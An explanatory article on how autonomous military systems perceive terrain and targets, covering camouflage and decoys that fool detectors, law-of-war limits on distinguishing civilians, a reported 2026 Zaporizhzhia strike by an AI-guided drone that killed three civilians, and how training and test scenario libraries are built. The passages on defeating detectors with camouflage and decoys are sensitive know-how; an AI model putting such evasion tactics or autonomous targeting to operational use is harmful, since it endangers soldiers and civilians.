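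An autonomous vehicle must also assess the ground to decide where it can drive. A typical system uses lidar or a pair of cameras to build a grid map with the height and slope of each cell. A classifier adds labels such as "grass" or "rock". The software then gives each cell a penalty, and a planner picks the route with the lowest total penalty. This assumes that the ground's shape and appearance reveal what will happen to a vehicle that drives there, which is often untrue off the road.

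Tall grass reflects laser pulses, so it can look like a wall in a height map, and the robot stops even though it could easily drive through. If engineers train the robot to ignore grass, it may drive into a boulder behind the grass. Calm water can look like a flat, smooth surface or return no echo at all, and neither reading shows how deep it is. Mud may have the same colour and slope as firm soil. Whether it will hold a vehicle depends on how wet it is further down, how heavy the vehicle is and how many others have already churned it up, so the fifth robot in a column can get stuck on a patch that the first one crossed.

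Shell craters are hard to detect because a vehicle's sensor looks across them at a shallow angle, so the near edge hides the bottom. For a sensor two metres above the ground, a rock one metre high and 30 metres ahead fills about 1.9 degrees of the view, while a crater one metre wide at the same distance fills about 0.12 degrees. A vehicle at 30 miles per hour covers those 30 metres in a little over two seconds. Shelling also makes stored maps out of date, since a road that was open in yesterday's satellite image may now be rubble.

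DARPA's RACER programme (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) aimed to develop software that could drive off-road as well as a soldier. DARPA reported that in the first experiment, in the Californian desert in 2022, the teams' vehicles made more than 40 autonomous runs of about two miles each, at just under 20 miles per hour. In Texas in late 2023, uncrewed vehicles covered more than 150 miles in total over varied natural terrain, at up to 30 miles per hour.

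That is progress on ground with vegetation, slopes and ditches, and it shows that unfamiliar terrain need not stop a well-built system. It is weaker evidence about a battlefield, because the test areas had no shelling or dug traps, and the total miles driven doesn't show how often or how badly the software misjudged the ground.

### Camouflage and decoys

An opponent who discovers a detector's weakness will use it again, whereas the weather does not adapt to the detector. Average accuracy can therefore overstate how well a detector will perform against an opponent. Suppose a detector finds 90% of vehicles in each of nine paint schemes and 10% in a tenth. Its average across the ten schemes is 82%, but it will find only 10% of vehicles once the enemy repaints them all in the tenth scheme.

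Camouflage can defeat recognition even when the vehicle remains visible. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested detectors on 303 real photographs of military vehicles under foliage, nets or multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to work against several kinds of sensor at once. Most were ground-level close-ups in which the vehicle was still clearly visible. Detectors trained only on uncamouflaged vehicles nevertheless performed substantially worse, mainly because the covering hid the details that distinguish one type of tracked, turreted vehicle from another. In war, such a detector could confuse an enemy's howitzer with a friendly one.

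A group of US Marines evaded a detector without any special equipment, according to Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). The detector came from Squad X, a DARPA programme to help infantry squads notice what is around them. Eight Marines spent six days helping to train it, according to Futurism, and then tried to reach it unnoticed. Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes* reports that two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, giggling, and another held branches and posed as a tree. The detector missed all of them. A human sentry would have found a moving, giggling box suspicious, but the detector had learned how people look and move when they walk, and could not recognise an attempt to get past it.

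This was one informal trial of an experimental system several years ago, with Marines who had just watched it being trained. Still, it fits a more general finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects threaten US military systems less than academic research implies. These attacks use patterns precisely calculated to make a model err. They are difficult to design and deploy, and an opponent often has cheaper and more effective methods that need no knowledge of the model, presumably including a cardboard box.

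Camouflage limits automatic targeting in Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the targets are camouflaged. The figure is one manufacturer's estimate, with no count of the targets that human pilots miss. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, though he considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives, where vehicles move in the open.

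*Zebra Trucks* (Chapple, 2026) describes Russian military vehicles painted in bold patterns like those on First World War ships, which could potentially hide them from Ukrainian drones. A person spots a striped truck at once, but software may not. The Ukrainian-language version, *Камуфляж «зебри»*, quotes the likely reason, which is that a drone becomes less effective if its database contains nothing like the truck. The AI experts Chapple cites expect any vivid pattern to work only briefly. Once software had been trained on a few hundred labelled pictures of striped trucks, the stripes would probably become an excellent way to recognise Russian trucks.

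Decoys are meant to cause the opposite error, in which a system reports a threat that isn't there. Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed foam and wooden drones along with armed ones, according to Maurin's *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026). On radar, they look enough like the armed drones that defenders treat them as threats, and media reports estimate that they make up about half of the swarms. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. A defender who shoots down a decoy with a $500,000 interceptor spends at least 50 times what the decoy cost.

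Those decoys work against air defences, in which people still make many of the decisions. It is less clear whether they also fool automated classifiers in combat. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, has a commercial interest in the idea, but even he presents it as a proposal, not an observed result. He also expects a false signature to lose its value once a classifier has learned from confirmed examples, so decoys, like zebra stripes, depend on being new.

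### Certain to fail, but nobody knows how

Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, that an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, accurate, relevant and similar to the data its developers used. These conditions are hard to meet in war, because conflict zones are harsh, change quickly and contain people who are trying to corrupt the data. Systems will therefore sometimes perform worse in the field than in tests. Some of the resulting failures are inevitable but impossible to anticipate, and he calls these "known unknowns".

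It may sound contradictory to be sure of a failure that nobody can foresee, but insurers reason this way about house fires. Suppose that a detector has a 0.1% chance per mission of meeting some condition that nobody tested and misreading it badly. Over 5,000 independent missions, the chance of at least one such failure is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

The calculation doesn't require a description of the failure. An insurer can estimate the 0.1% from records of past fires, but nobody has such records for a new weapon in a new war, and the enemy can raise the probability of failure.

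The difference between known and unknown errors matters to the soldiers who rely on the machine, as Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* illustrates with two examples. If testing has shown that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for that mistake. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people, and this never came up in testing, they have no reason to doubt it until after the shooting, especially if the machine reports high confidence.

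In UNIDIR (2021), the institute's announcement of the report, Holland Michel goes further and calls autonomous systems unique because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" seems too strong, since power grids and tired sentries also fail in ways that nobody foresaw. The argument also establishes only that failures will happen, while a commander needs to know whether to expect one in a hundred missions or one in a million. A detector does differ from a sentry in that thousands of drones can run it and share its flaws, whereas one sentry who overlooks a somersaulting intruder is a local problem.

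### More sensors, more data

Engineers can reduce these failures by adding sensors that fail under different conditions and by training on more varied data. RAND found that combining data from different types of sensor further reduces the risk from adversarial attacks. The weather table suggests that it also helps in fog, which blinds a camera but hardly affects radar.

The benefit depends on whether the sensors fail independently. Suppose that a camera, a thermal camera and a radar each miss 20% of vehicles. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, all three miss the same vehicle only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of the vehicles carry camouflage that works against all three, so that each sensor misses 70% of those vehicles. To keep its overall rate at 20%, each sensor must miss about 14% of the others. The share that all three miss is then

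0.9 × 0.144³ + 0.1 × 0.7³ ≈ 3.7%,

more than four times the first estimate, though no single sensor has become worse. If the enemy puts the same camouflage on every vehicle, the share rises to 34%.

A system with several sensors also needs a rule for when they disagree. If one sensor's report is enough, a decoy has to fool only one sensor, and false alarms become more common. Three sensors that each raise a false alarm 5% of the time produce at least one in about 14% of cases, assuming independence. Requiring all three to agree reduces false alarms, but an opponent can then avoid detection by hiding from any one of them.

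More varied training data works best when someone knows what to add. Stein and colleagues had only 360 training photographs, 24 for each of 15 types of vehicle, so they used image-editing AI to draw camouflage onto them. Training on the edited pictures as well raised the detection score, on a scale of 0 to 100, by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for nets. Covering parts of the vehicles with black bars helped less. Multi-spectral camouflage was harder because the image generators had been trained on hardly any examples of it. The score rose by 4.4 points, and only after the researchers had adapted a generator with 14 real examples. The method was less effective for less familiar camouflage, and it depended on photographs of that camouflage already existing.

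Photographs of military targets for training recognition systems are scarce. Defense One pointed out that developers of driverless cars can film pedestrians and streetlights whenever they like, but Chinese and Russian missiles can rarely be photographed from every side. *YOLOatr* (2025), a study of target recognition in thermal video, attributes the shortage of labelled military images to secrecy. Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. Even the datasets that do exist may not be enough to train a detector that works in all conditions. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) lists infrared drone datasets that cover towns and countryside, day and night, and various altitudes and kinds of weather. It finds that the differences between and within these datasets are so large that a detector trained on some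 has trouble with others.

This approach works against fog, familiar nets and last month's paint, and it will keep improving as image generators and general-purpose models do. But it does not cover the enemy's next change. After that change, drones in the air keep using the old detector, with its old confidence, until someone notices the errors, collects examples, retrains the model and sends out the update. The speed of this process then matters most. Maven's early updates took about a week, and Ukraine now collects combat footage on shared platforms partly to speed up this kind of retraining.

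## Civilians and judgments that depend on context

Even a detector that worked perfectly in snow, jungle and smoke could not determine whom a weapon may lawfully attack. Shape is enough to identify a tank, but not a civilian. A figure in a field may be a fighter, a farmer with a tool, a medic, a soldier trying to surrender or one too badly wounded to fight. The person's status depends mostly on facts the image does not show, such as what they did ten minutes ago and which side they are helping, and it can change while the camera is on them.

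### What the law requires

Three rules of the law of war govern attacks. They appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also regards them as customary law, which binds countries that never joined the treaty.

| Rule | What it requires | What someone has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objectives. Spare civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and spare anyone who is surrendering or too sick or wounded to fight. In case of doubt, presume that a person is a civilian. | Who the person is, what he is doing and why, and whether he is still fighting |
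| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. | Who will be nearby at the moment of impact, including behind walls, and what the strike is worth to the wider operation |
| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target, reduce harm to civilians and call off the attack if the facts change. | What has changed since the decision to attack, and whether a safer weapon, moment or target is available |

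A camera records few of these facts. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2025) gives two examples. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps his protection from attack, but one who steals them for the enemy is a lawful target while he is doing it, and the two thefts may look identical. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate.

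The law places these duties on people. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it compares its sensor readings with a "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle, and attacks when they match. The commander therefore has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and time in which it is active. That is feasible when the targets are enemy warships, which remain military whatever they are doing. The ICRC considers it difficult or impossible when the targets are people, whose status can change within seconds, and wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

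### A person carrying a long object

A drone above a dirt road might correctly report "person carrying long object" with 97% confidence. Whether anyone may attack this person depends first on where he is. Near a village at harvest time, perhaps 49 of every 50 people carrying long objects have hoes or lengths of pipe, and one is a fighter with a rifle. On a ridge from which somebody shot at a patrol two minutes ago, perhaps half are fighters.

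The person now crouches at the edge of the road. Fighters do this to bury bombs, and farmers do it to clear ditches. If a fighter would crouch there 40% of the time and a farmer 10%, crouching multiplies the odds that he is a fighter by four:

- near the village, 1/49 × 4 = 4/49, a probability of about 7.5%;
- on the ridge, 1/1 × 4 = 4/1, a probability of 80%.

The drone's report is the same in both places, and raising its confidence from 97% to 100% would change almost nothing. The answer depends on the other numbers, which nobody has measured for this road this week. The enemy can also change them, because a fighter who knows that drones spare farmers can carry a hoe and act like a farmer.

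A sharper image that showed a rifle would be only limited evidence that someone is a fighter, since in some places herders carry rifles to guard their animals and wedding guests fire them into the air. Being 80% certain that someone is a fighter doesn't settle whether an attack is lawful, because the law sets no percentage threshold, and the ICRC denies that such assessments can be reduced to numbers at all. Even someone known to be a fighter may put down his weapon and raise his hands, and a sensor might not distinguish that movement from a soldier preparing to shoot.

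*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road that military forces often used, and suspected a bomb. The crew did not have to attack at once, so they moved to look from another angle and saw that the two were children.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. According to Meduza's summary of that report, *NYT* (2026), investigators believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. As the drone approaches, they believe, its software picks the final target without human help, from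 types of object it has learned to recognise. In this case the targets were reportedly propane tanks. The drone hit a wall before reaching them and exploded, scattering fragments, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026).

This explanation comes from one side in the war (Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators), but they have physical evidence for it. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that attacked together sent no radio signals. Investigators found that such drones contained a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its unencrypted memory held terrain images, as well as code that showed which kinds of target the software had learned to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures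 showed its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

That is good evidence that Russia was sending autonomous drones to the city. The evidence about the drone that killed the three people is weaker, because its wreckage does not appear in the newspaper's article. It is also unclear whether the software had already selected a tank when the drone hit the wall, and whether it could detect people. Neither Meduza nor The Insider quotes a Russian response.

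Nothing in these accounts suggests that the software mistook the three for soldiers. It was searching for propane tanks, and if it had worked as intended, the explosion might have killed more people. A petrol station is normally a civilian object. It becomes a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action at the time and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The people who sent the drone had to make that judgment, and a software error does not excuse them from it. Autonomy did remove a last chance to see people and turn away, which a pilot with a video link would have had. The pilot might not have taken that chance, though, and might have flown the drone into the same wall.

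Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that "the drone operators selected a target category, not a victim." He also recounts an earlier case near Bakhmut, where a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. According to the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the operators only have to launch such a weapon, knowing that it will kill everything in the area they have chosen. Instead of judging each person, they judge once that everyone in the area is a lawful target. That judgment may be right about a field at the front, but it makes no exception for a medic or a wounded man. The ICRC warns that large-scale use of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or wounds may amount to denying quarter, the war crime of fighting so that nobody survives. It repeated the concern in August (ICRC, 2026).

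### How people get it wrong

Soldiers also attack the wrong people, and a machine's mistakes should be compared with theirs. Lewis and Ilachinski work at CNA, an American research organisation that has analysed about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In about half the cases in Afghanistan, the forces had attacked the civilians themselves, mistaking them for the enemy. The US military had assumed that civilians usually died because they were close to a genuine target.

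Lewis and Ilachinski divide these misidentifications into two kinds. In a misperception, a person's appearance or behaviour seems threatening. In a misassociation, correct information about a real target is attached to the wrong person, for instance when a surveillance team following the right car switches to another without noticing. Some misperceptions come from differences in custom. For example, soldiers at checkpoints shone green lasers at approaching cars to warn them to stop, but drivers took green to mean "go" and kept driving, and the soldiers shot at them.

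A US military strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, including children. The military had mistaken an aid worker driving a car for a suicide bomber. The car had reportedly stopped at his organisation's premises that day. Analysts routinely checked whether a vehicle visited suspected enemy locations, but they had no matching procedure for visits that suggest a driver is harmless. Ambiguous signs could therefore count against him more easily than in his favour.

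CNA's records are limited as a standard of comparison because they contain only incidents in which civilians came to harm. They show which mistakes people make but not how often they make them. The helicopter crew that held its fire, for example, would not appear among the 2,000 cases. Most of the incidents come from wars against fighters without uniforms, and the proportions may differ in wars between regular armies.

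In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), Ray Ramos describes an error he made while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. In August 2009, the platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and another nearly lost his sight to a ricochet. The victims were fellow soldiers, not civilians, but the failure was of the same kind, because several sources agreed on a wrong conclusion.

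Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he opposes letting a machine decide in close ground combat, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He argues that a child crouching by the road on a ruined street may be playing, hiding, injured or laying a bomb. In his view, soldiers weigh intent and social cues, while a computer only compares patterns of pixels.

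His own story doesn't quite support this, because human judgment failed on the mountain. It also doesn't show that a machine would have done better. Given the same intercepts and sightings, a program might well have reached the same conclusion, unless it also had reliable positions for the friendly troops. Ramos could at least tell his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his.

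### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect its own life, so it can wait until the situation is clear. It feels no fear, anger or fatigue, and its designers can program it to revise its first assessment when new data contradict it. Arkin claims that robots would make fewer mistakes than people, not that they would make none.

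CNA's findings partly support him. At checkpoints in Iraq, soldiers often fired on cars at distances far greater than self-defence required. A robot could let the car come closer and risk only itself, provided nobody was standing behind it. But fear does not explain the misunderstanding over green lasers, and the operators of the Kabul drone were in no personal danger. A machine with the same one-sided list of suspicious locations would probably have made the same error.

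In *The Concept of the Human in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) objects that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and understands rationally. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula expects autonomous weapons with suitable controls to improve compliance with the law and thinks a ban would be counterproductive.

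*Killing Made Easy*, by the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, gives two reasons to doubt that robots can tell civilians from combatants. A programmer can write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the instruction is useless without a precise definition of a civilian, and the 1977 treaty defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. Even with a definition, a robot's sensors could establish little more than that something is human. Knowing whom to attack in a war without uniforms requires understanding people's intentions. Sharkey mentions children forced to carry empty rifles, and insurgents burying their dead. He concedes that if all enemy fighters wore clearly marked uniforms, the problem might not differ much from that of ordinary bombardment.

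The argument about definitions is much weaker now, because learned models recognise many things that nobody can define. The argument about missing information is stronger, because training cannot recover facts that the sensors did not record. It applies equally to a human operator who sees only the same video, but a person can also ask another unit or wait until the figure stands up. A machine could do some of this too, though a drone without an antenna cannot ask anyone. Sharkey wrote before large language models, which can combine images with maps and written reports and suggest innocent explanations for what they show. The dispute is therefore about whether a weapon in the field can get enough context and use it properly in circumstances unlike its training.

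Lewis and Ilachinski suggest using AI more modestly, to warn people that a civilian has entered the target area, that a tracked car may have been swapped for another, or that a roof carries a red cross. Errors by such software are less dangerous than errors by an autonomous weapon. A false warning delays an attack, and a missed one leaves soldiers no worse informed than they would be without the software, as long as they don't treat the lack of a warning as proof that no civilians are there.

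### What evidence would decide it

A fair test would give trained soldiers and a machine the same information about real incidents whose outcomes investigators have established. The incidents would have to include cases where people rightly held their fire, and customs and ways of surrendering that were absent from the machine's training. The testers would count harmed civilians and missed fighters separately, because a weapon that never fired would harm no civilians but miss every fighter. The results would support Arkin if the machine made fewer errors than the soldiers even in the unfamiliar cases, and Sharkey if it did well on average but its errors were concentrated in those cases.

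Results from combat would be more convincing, and CNA already uses a suitable measure, the share of strikes that harm civilians. If that share were 1% for people and 0.5% for machines, a standard statistical test would need about 4,700 strikes by each to detect the difference reliably. The missions would also have to be comparable, because the rate depends on the enemy's tactics, the type of operation and the surroundings, such as whether the strikes are in empty fields or over towns.

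Some objections would remain even after a clear result. The ICRC maintains that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, however accurate the machine is. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that replacing a role that relied on human judgment changes the character of war, and that this change matters morally in itself.

The combat data will also be hard to collect. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when jamming cuts a drone off behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what it saw or attacked, even after the strike. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned what they did partly because some of the drones failed to explode.

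## How "what-if" scenario databases are built

An army can prepare a machine for unfamiliar situations by collecting examples in advance. It can build two different kinds of library, and people often use the word "scenario" for both. One holds labelled images. An entry might be a picture with a box around a vehicle and the correct label, "tank", and developers use millions of these to train a detector. The other holds situations that unfold and demand a choice, and the outcome depends on what the system does. For example, a jet approaches an ammunition store, a parked launcher starts to drive towards it, and the system must continue, turn away or ask someone.

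Neither library can replace the other. More pictures of launchers would not have saved the jet in Scenario Zero, because it already had their locations. A planner that passes every simulated scenario can still fail in the field if the simulator supplied each launcher's position and a real camera misses one under a net.

### Ukraine's five million frames

Avengers Labs is a Ukrainian platform where companies train AI models on footage from the war. It holds 5 million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA, the army's battle-management system, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. Thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors supply the data, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK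 and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* calls the collection "a labeled library of what Russian forces look like from a drone's camera".

Five million consecutive frames would make only about 46 hours of video at 30 frames per second. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the number of different vehicles, places and kinds of weather matters more than the total number of frames. The ministry's announcement doesn't give those numbers.

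The ministry reports that a detection system trained on these frames now processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time. Many news outlets have repeated these figures, but they come from the ministry, which runs the platform and licenses it to companies. The 70% is also hard to interpret, because nobody can count missed targets until somebody finds them. Suppose 1,000 vehicles are in view, analysts and software together find 800, and the software finds 560 of those. Measured against those 800, the software scores 70%, although it has found only 56% of the vehicles in view. The ministry doesn't say how it counted and gives no figure for false detections, which were a serious problem for Project Maven.

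Brave1 Dataroom is a narrower collection, with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes it in *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* as a secure environment built on software from the American company Palantir. Its first purpose is to help interceptor drones find and destroy Shaheds. It opened in January 2026, and more than 100 companies were using it by June, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom* (2026). By late November, more than 130 companies had developed over 1,000 models there, according to the Ukrainian computer magazine Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* (2026).

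The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* refers to training on "scenarios" that closely match modern combat. These are labelled images of targets, such as Shahed drones, from different sensors, in different weather and at different times of day. Dataroom is somewhat closer to a scenario library than Avengers Labs is, because companies can also test interception algorithms there, and interception requires a series of steering decisions. But the ministry describes Dataroom's contents only as datasets of targets and does not mention situations with a pass criterion.

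Ukraine controls access to both collections. Companies that apply to Avengers Labs must have no Russian ties among their owners or managers, no business in Russia, no sanctions against them and no operations in occupied territory. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced in March 2026 that allies could also train models on Ukrainian data. Britain became the first foreign partner. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the British defence ministry has invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses. The companies work inside a secure perimeter and can't download the dataset. Ukraine also anonymises the data and delays their release to protect its troops. *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*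 (Singsit, 2026) reports that Denmark signed a letter of intent in November. LB.ua's *Brave1 Dataroom обєднають з Avengers Labs для розвитку військових ШІ-моделей* (2026) reports that Ukraine is now merging the two platforms and that Avengers Labs will be the main environment for training and testing.

The secrecy helps protect the troops who filmed the data, and there is also a good military reason for it. If Russia obtained the library, it could see which of its vehicles and paint schemes Ukrainian detectors had never been trained on.

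### From a sentence to a runnable test

A scenario takes more work to build than a labelled image. The builders start by choosing the operational design domain, because it determines what they have to describe. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) compares a system for motorways with one for parking garages. Scenarios for the motorway system need terms for bends, lanes and weather, while those for the garage system need terms for the building's layout and may not need any for weather. Scenarios for a jet that attacks defended targets need terms for launchers, terrain and no-fire zones.

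Next, the builders describe situations at three levels of detail, which Menzel and colleagues proposed because engineers and computers need different kinds of description. The first level uses words, so that the experts who look for hazards can read scenarios, argue about them and invent new ones. The other two use the numbers that a simulator needs. The second gives ranges, for designers who set requirements, and the third gives exact values, for anyone who wants to repeat a test.

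| Level | Contents | Road example | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words from an agreed vocabulary | On a bend in a two-lane motorway, a car follows a truck in the right-hand lane | A jet attacks an ammunition store that two missile launchers defend |
| Logical | A range for each parameter, if possible with probabilities, and conditions that link the parameters | Lane width 3.5–3.75 m; curve radius 600–1,200 m; truck ahead of car | Missile range 40–70 km; each launcher 5–20 km from the store |
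| Concrete | One exact value for each parameter | Lane width 3.6 m; radius 850 m; truck 40 m ahead | Missile range 57 km; launchers 8 and 12 km from the store |

(The car and the truck come from Menzel and colleagues. The numbers and the military example are illustrations.)

Engineers get from the functional to the logical level by replacing every word with parameters. "Follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. "Truck" may need a length, a weight and an engine power. Other conditions prevent absurd combinations. For instance, a car that overtakes must be faster than the one it passes, and a missile launcher can't be in a lake.

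A range such as 40–70 km contains infinitely many values, so engineers pick a few to represent the rest. They can divide the range into groups where they expect the system to behave similarly and test one value from each, or they can test values on both sides of a boundary. If the jet's route passes 52 km from a launcher, testing missile ranges of 51.9 and 52.1 km is more informative than testing 41 and 42 km. Menzel and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques produce test cases systematically but don't determine how many are enough.

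A concrete scenario becomes a test only when somebody adds the expected behaviour and how far the system may deviate from it. On a motorway, the expected behaviour might be to keep at least a certain distance from the truck. In Scenario Zero, the jet passes if it destroys the store within the time limit and without losses.

This pass criterion can be the hardest part of a military entry to write. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a commander orders a robot to attack a house where the robot detects many children. The house, the order and the sensor readings are easy to describe, but the entry is unfinished until somebody decides whether the robot should obey. Armies would have to answer such questions in writing before the fighting, which is uncomfortable but may be one of the more useful effects of building a database.

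The finished entry has an identifier and lists the operational design domain, the conditions, the actors with their starting positions, the events with their triggers, and the pass criterion. An event might be "when the jet comes within 80 km, the second launcher starts driving west". For road vehicles, engineers often use two standard file formats, OpenSCENARIO for the actions and events and OpenDRIVE for the road, so that different simulators can run the same entry.

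### Where the entries come from

Some entries begin as recordings of real operations. Engineers use the sensor data to work out where everyone was at each moment, then extract the relevant part and convert it into parameters. The University of Waterloo's *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios*, an open-source collection for a traffic simulator, includes three scenarios reconstructed from video. Recorded events are known to be possible, and a large set of recordings also shows how often each parameter value occurs, which supplies the probabilities at the logical level.

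The recorded actors don't respond to the system under test, though. Suppose a driver in the recording braked because the car in front braked. If the tested car swerves instead, the recorded driver still brakes, now for no reason. Engineers can replace the recorded driver with a simulated one that reacts, but the test then depends on how well the simulation imitates drivers. Chadwick and colleagues write that historical data from military operations are usually too few or too unreliable to train accurate models, which is why they turned to simulators. Footage from Ukraine has increased the amount of data, but a video of a launcher doesn't show what its crew intended or which other options the drone's pilot considered.

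Experts can describe events that nobody has recorded. Soldiers have long prepared this way, and Chadwick and colleagues mention their wide range of "what if" training. Most of the Waterloo collection consists of runnable versions of the 2026 crash-avoidance tests from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), from an EU-funded project on AI in safety-critical systems, lists scenarios along with conditions that can trigger unsafe behaviour. Menzel and colleagues point out that experts from different fields describe the same situation in different detail, so they need a common vocabulary. A checklist such as SAIL-ON's eight levels of novelty can prompt people to ask what would happen if a sensor sent false data or the launchers changed their goal, but they may still miss important questions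 at any level.

Simulation generates more entries from scenarios that people have already described. The software takes a logical scenario, draws values from its ranges, runs each combination and keeps those in which the system fails or nearly fails. Timing is a practical difficulty. A car travelling at 50 km/h reaches a crossing 40 metres away in 2.9 seconds. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers 4 metres in that time, so he has to start 4 metres from the car's path to meet it. If the car slows down earlier for some other reason, he will have crossed before it arrives, and the run won't test whether the car can avoid him. The Waterloo team added a "forced-collision" algorithm for pedestrians and vehicles to its simulator, presumably to keep the two on course for each other. A simulated ambush needs a similar mechanism, since it is a poor test if the enemy opens fire before the robot arrives.

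Language models can supply entries by writing descriptions of situations and turning them into files that a simulator runs, while other generative models can produce the sensor data directly. In February 2026, the driverless-taxi company Waymo presented a model that generates matching camera and lidar data for scenes its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. For military simulation, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has developed GenWar, which connects language models to AFSIM, a simulation framework used by the US military. GenWar is designed to help people explore plans in wargames, so it is not evidence that generated scenarios make autonomous weapons safer, but the same connection could turn written situations into tests for an autonomous system.

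These models are probably good at catching obvious oversights. A current language model asked what might change about a missile launcher would almost certainly mention the range of its missiles. The models are less dependable for things with few published examples, as Stein and colleagues found when their image generators struggled with multi-spectral camouflage. A generated scene can also look right to a person and still be physically wrong. If its snow returns unrealistic lidar echoes, a system trained on the scene learns to handle echoes that real snow doesn't produce. People therefore still have to check whether a generated situation is possible and approve its pass criterion.

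### Databases for road vehicles

The Safety Pool Scenario Database is a joint project of the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI. When it opened to the public in 2022, it held over 250,000 scenarios, and more than 450 organisations had enrolled, according to Innovation News Network's *World's largest scenario database for automated vehicles opens to public*. Safety Pool's *Introduction* (2021) lists the World Economic Forum and a British government centre among the database's supporters.

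According to Autonomous Vehicle International, an organisation that submits a scenario earns credits based on how distinct and valid it is, and spends them to access scenarios from others. This is a sensible incentive, because otherwise the easiest way to contribute would be to submit the same lane change many times with slightly different speeds.

The total of 250,000 is hard to judge without knowing whether it refers to functional, logical or concrete scenarios. A single logical scenario with five parameters, each with ten values, yields 100,000 concrete scenarios. The 250,000 entries could therefore come from three situations or from many thousands, so a buyer should also ask for the number of functional scenarios.

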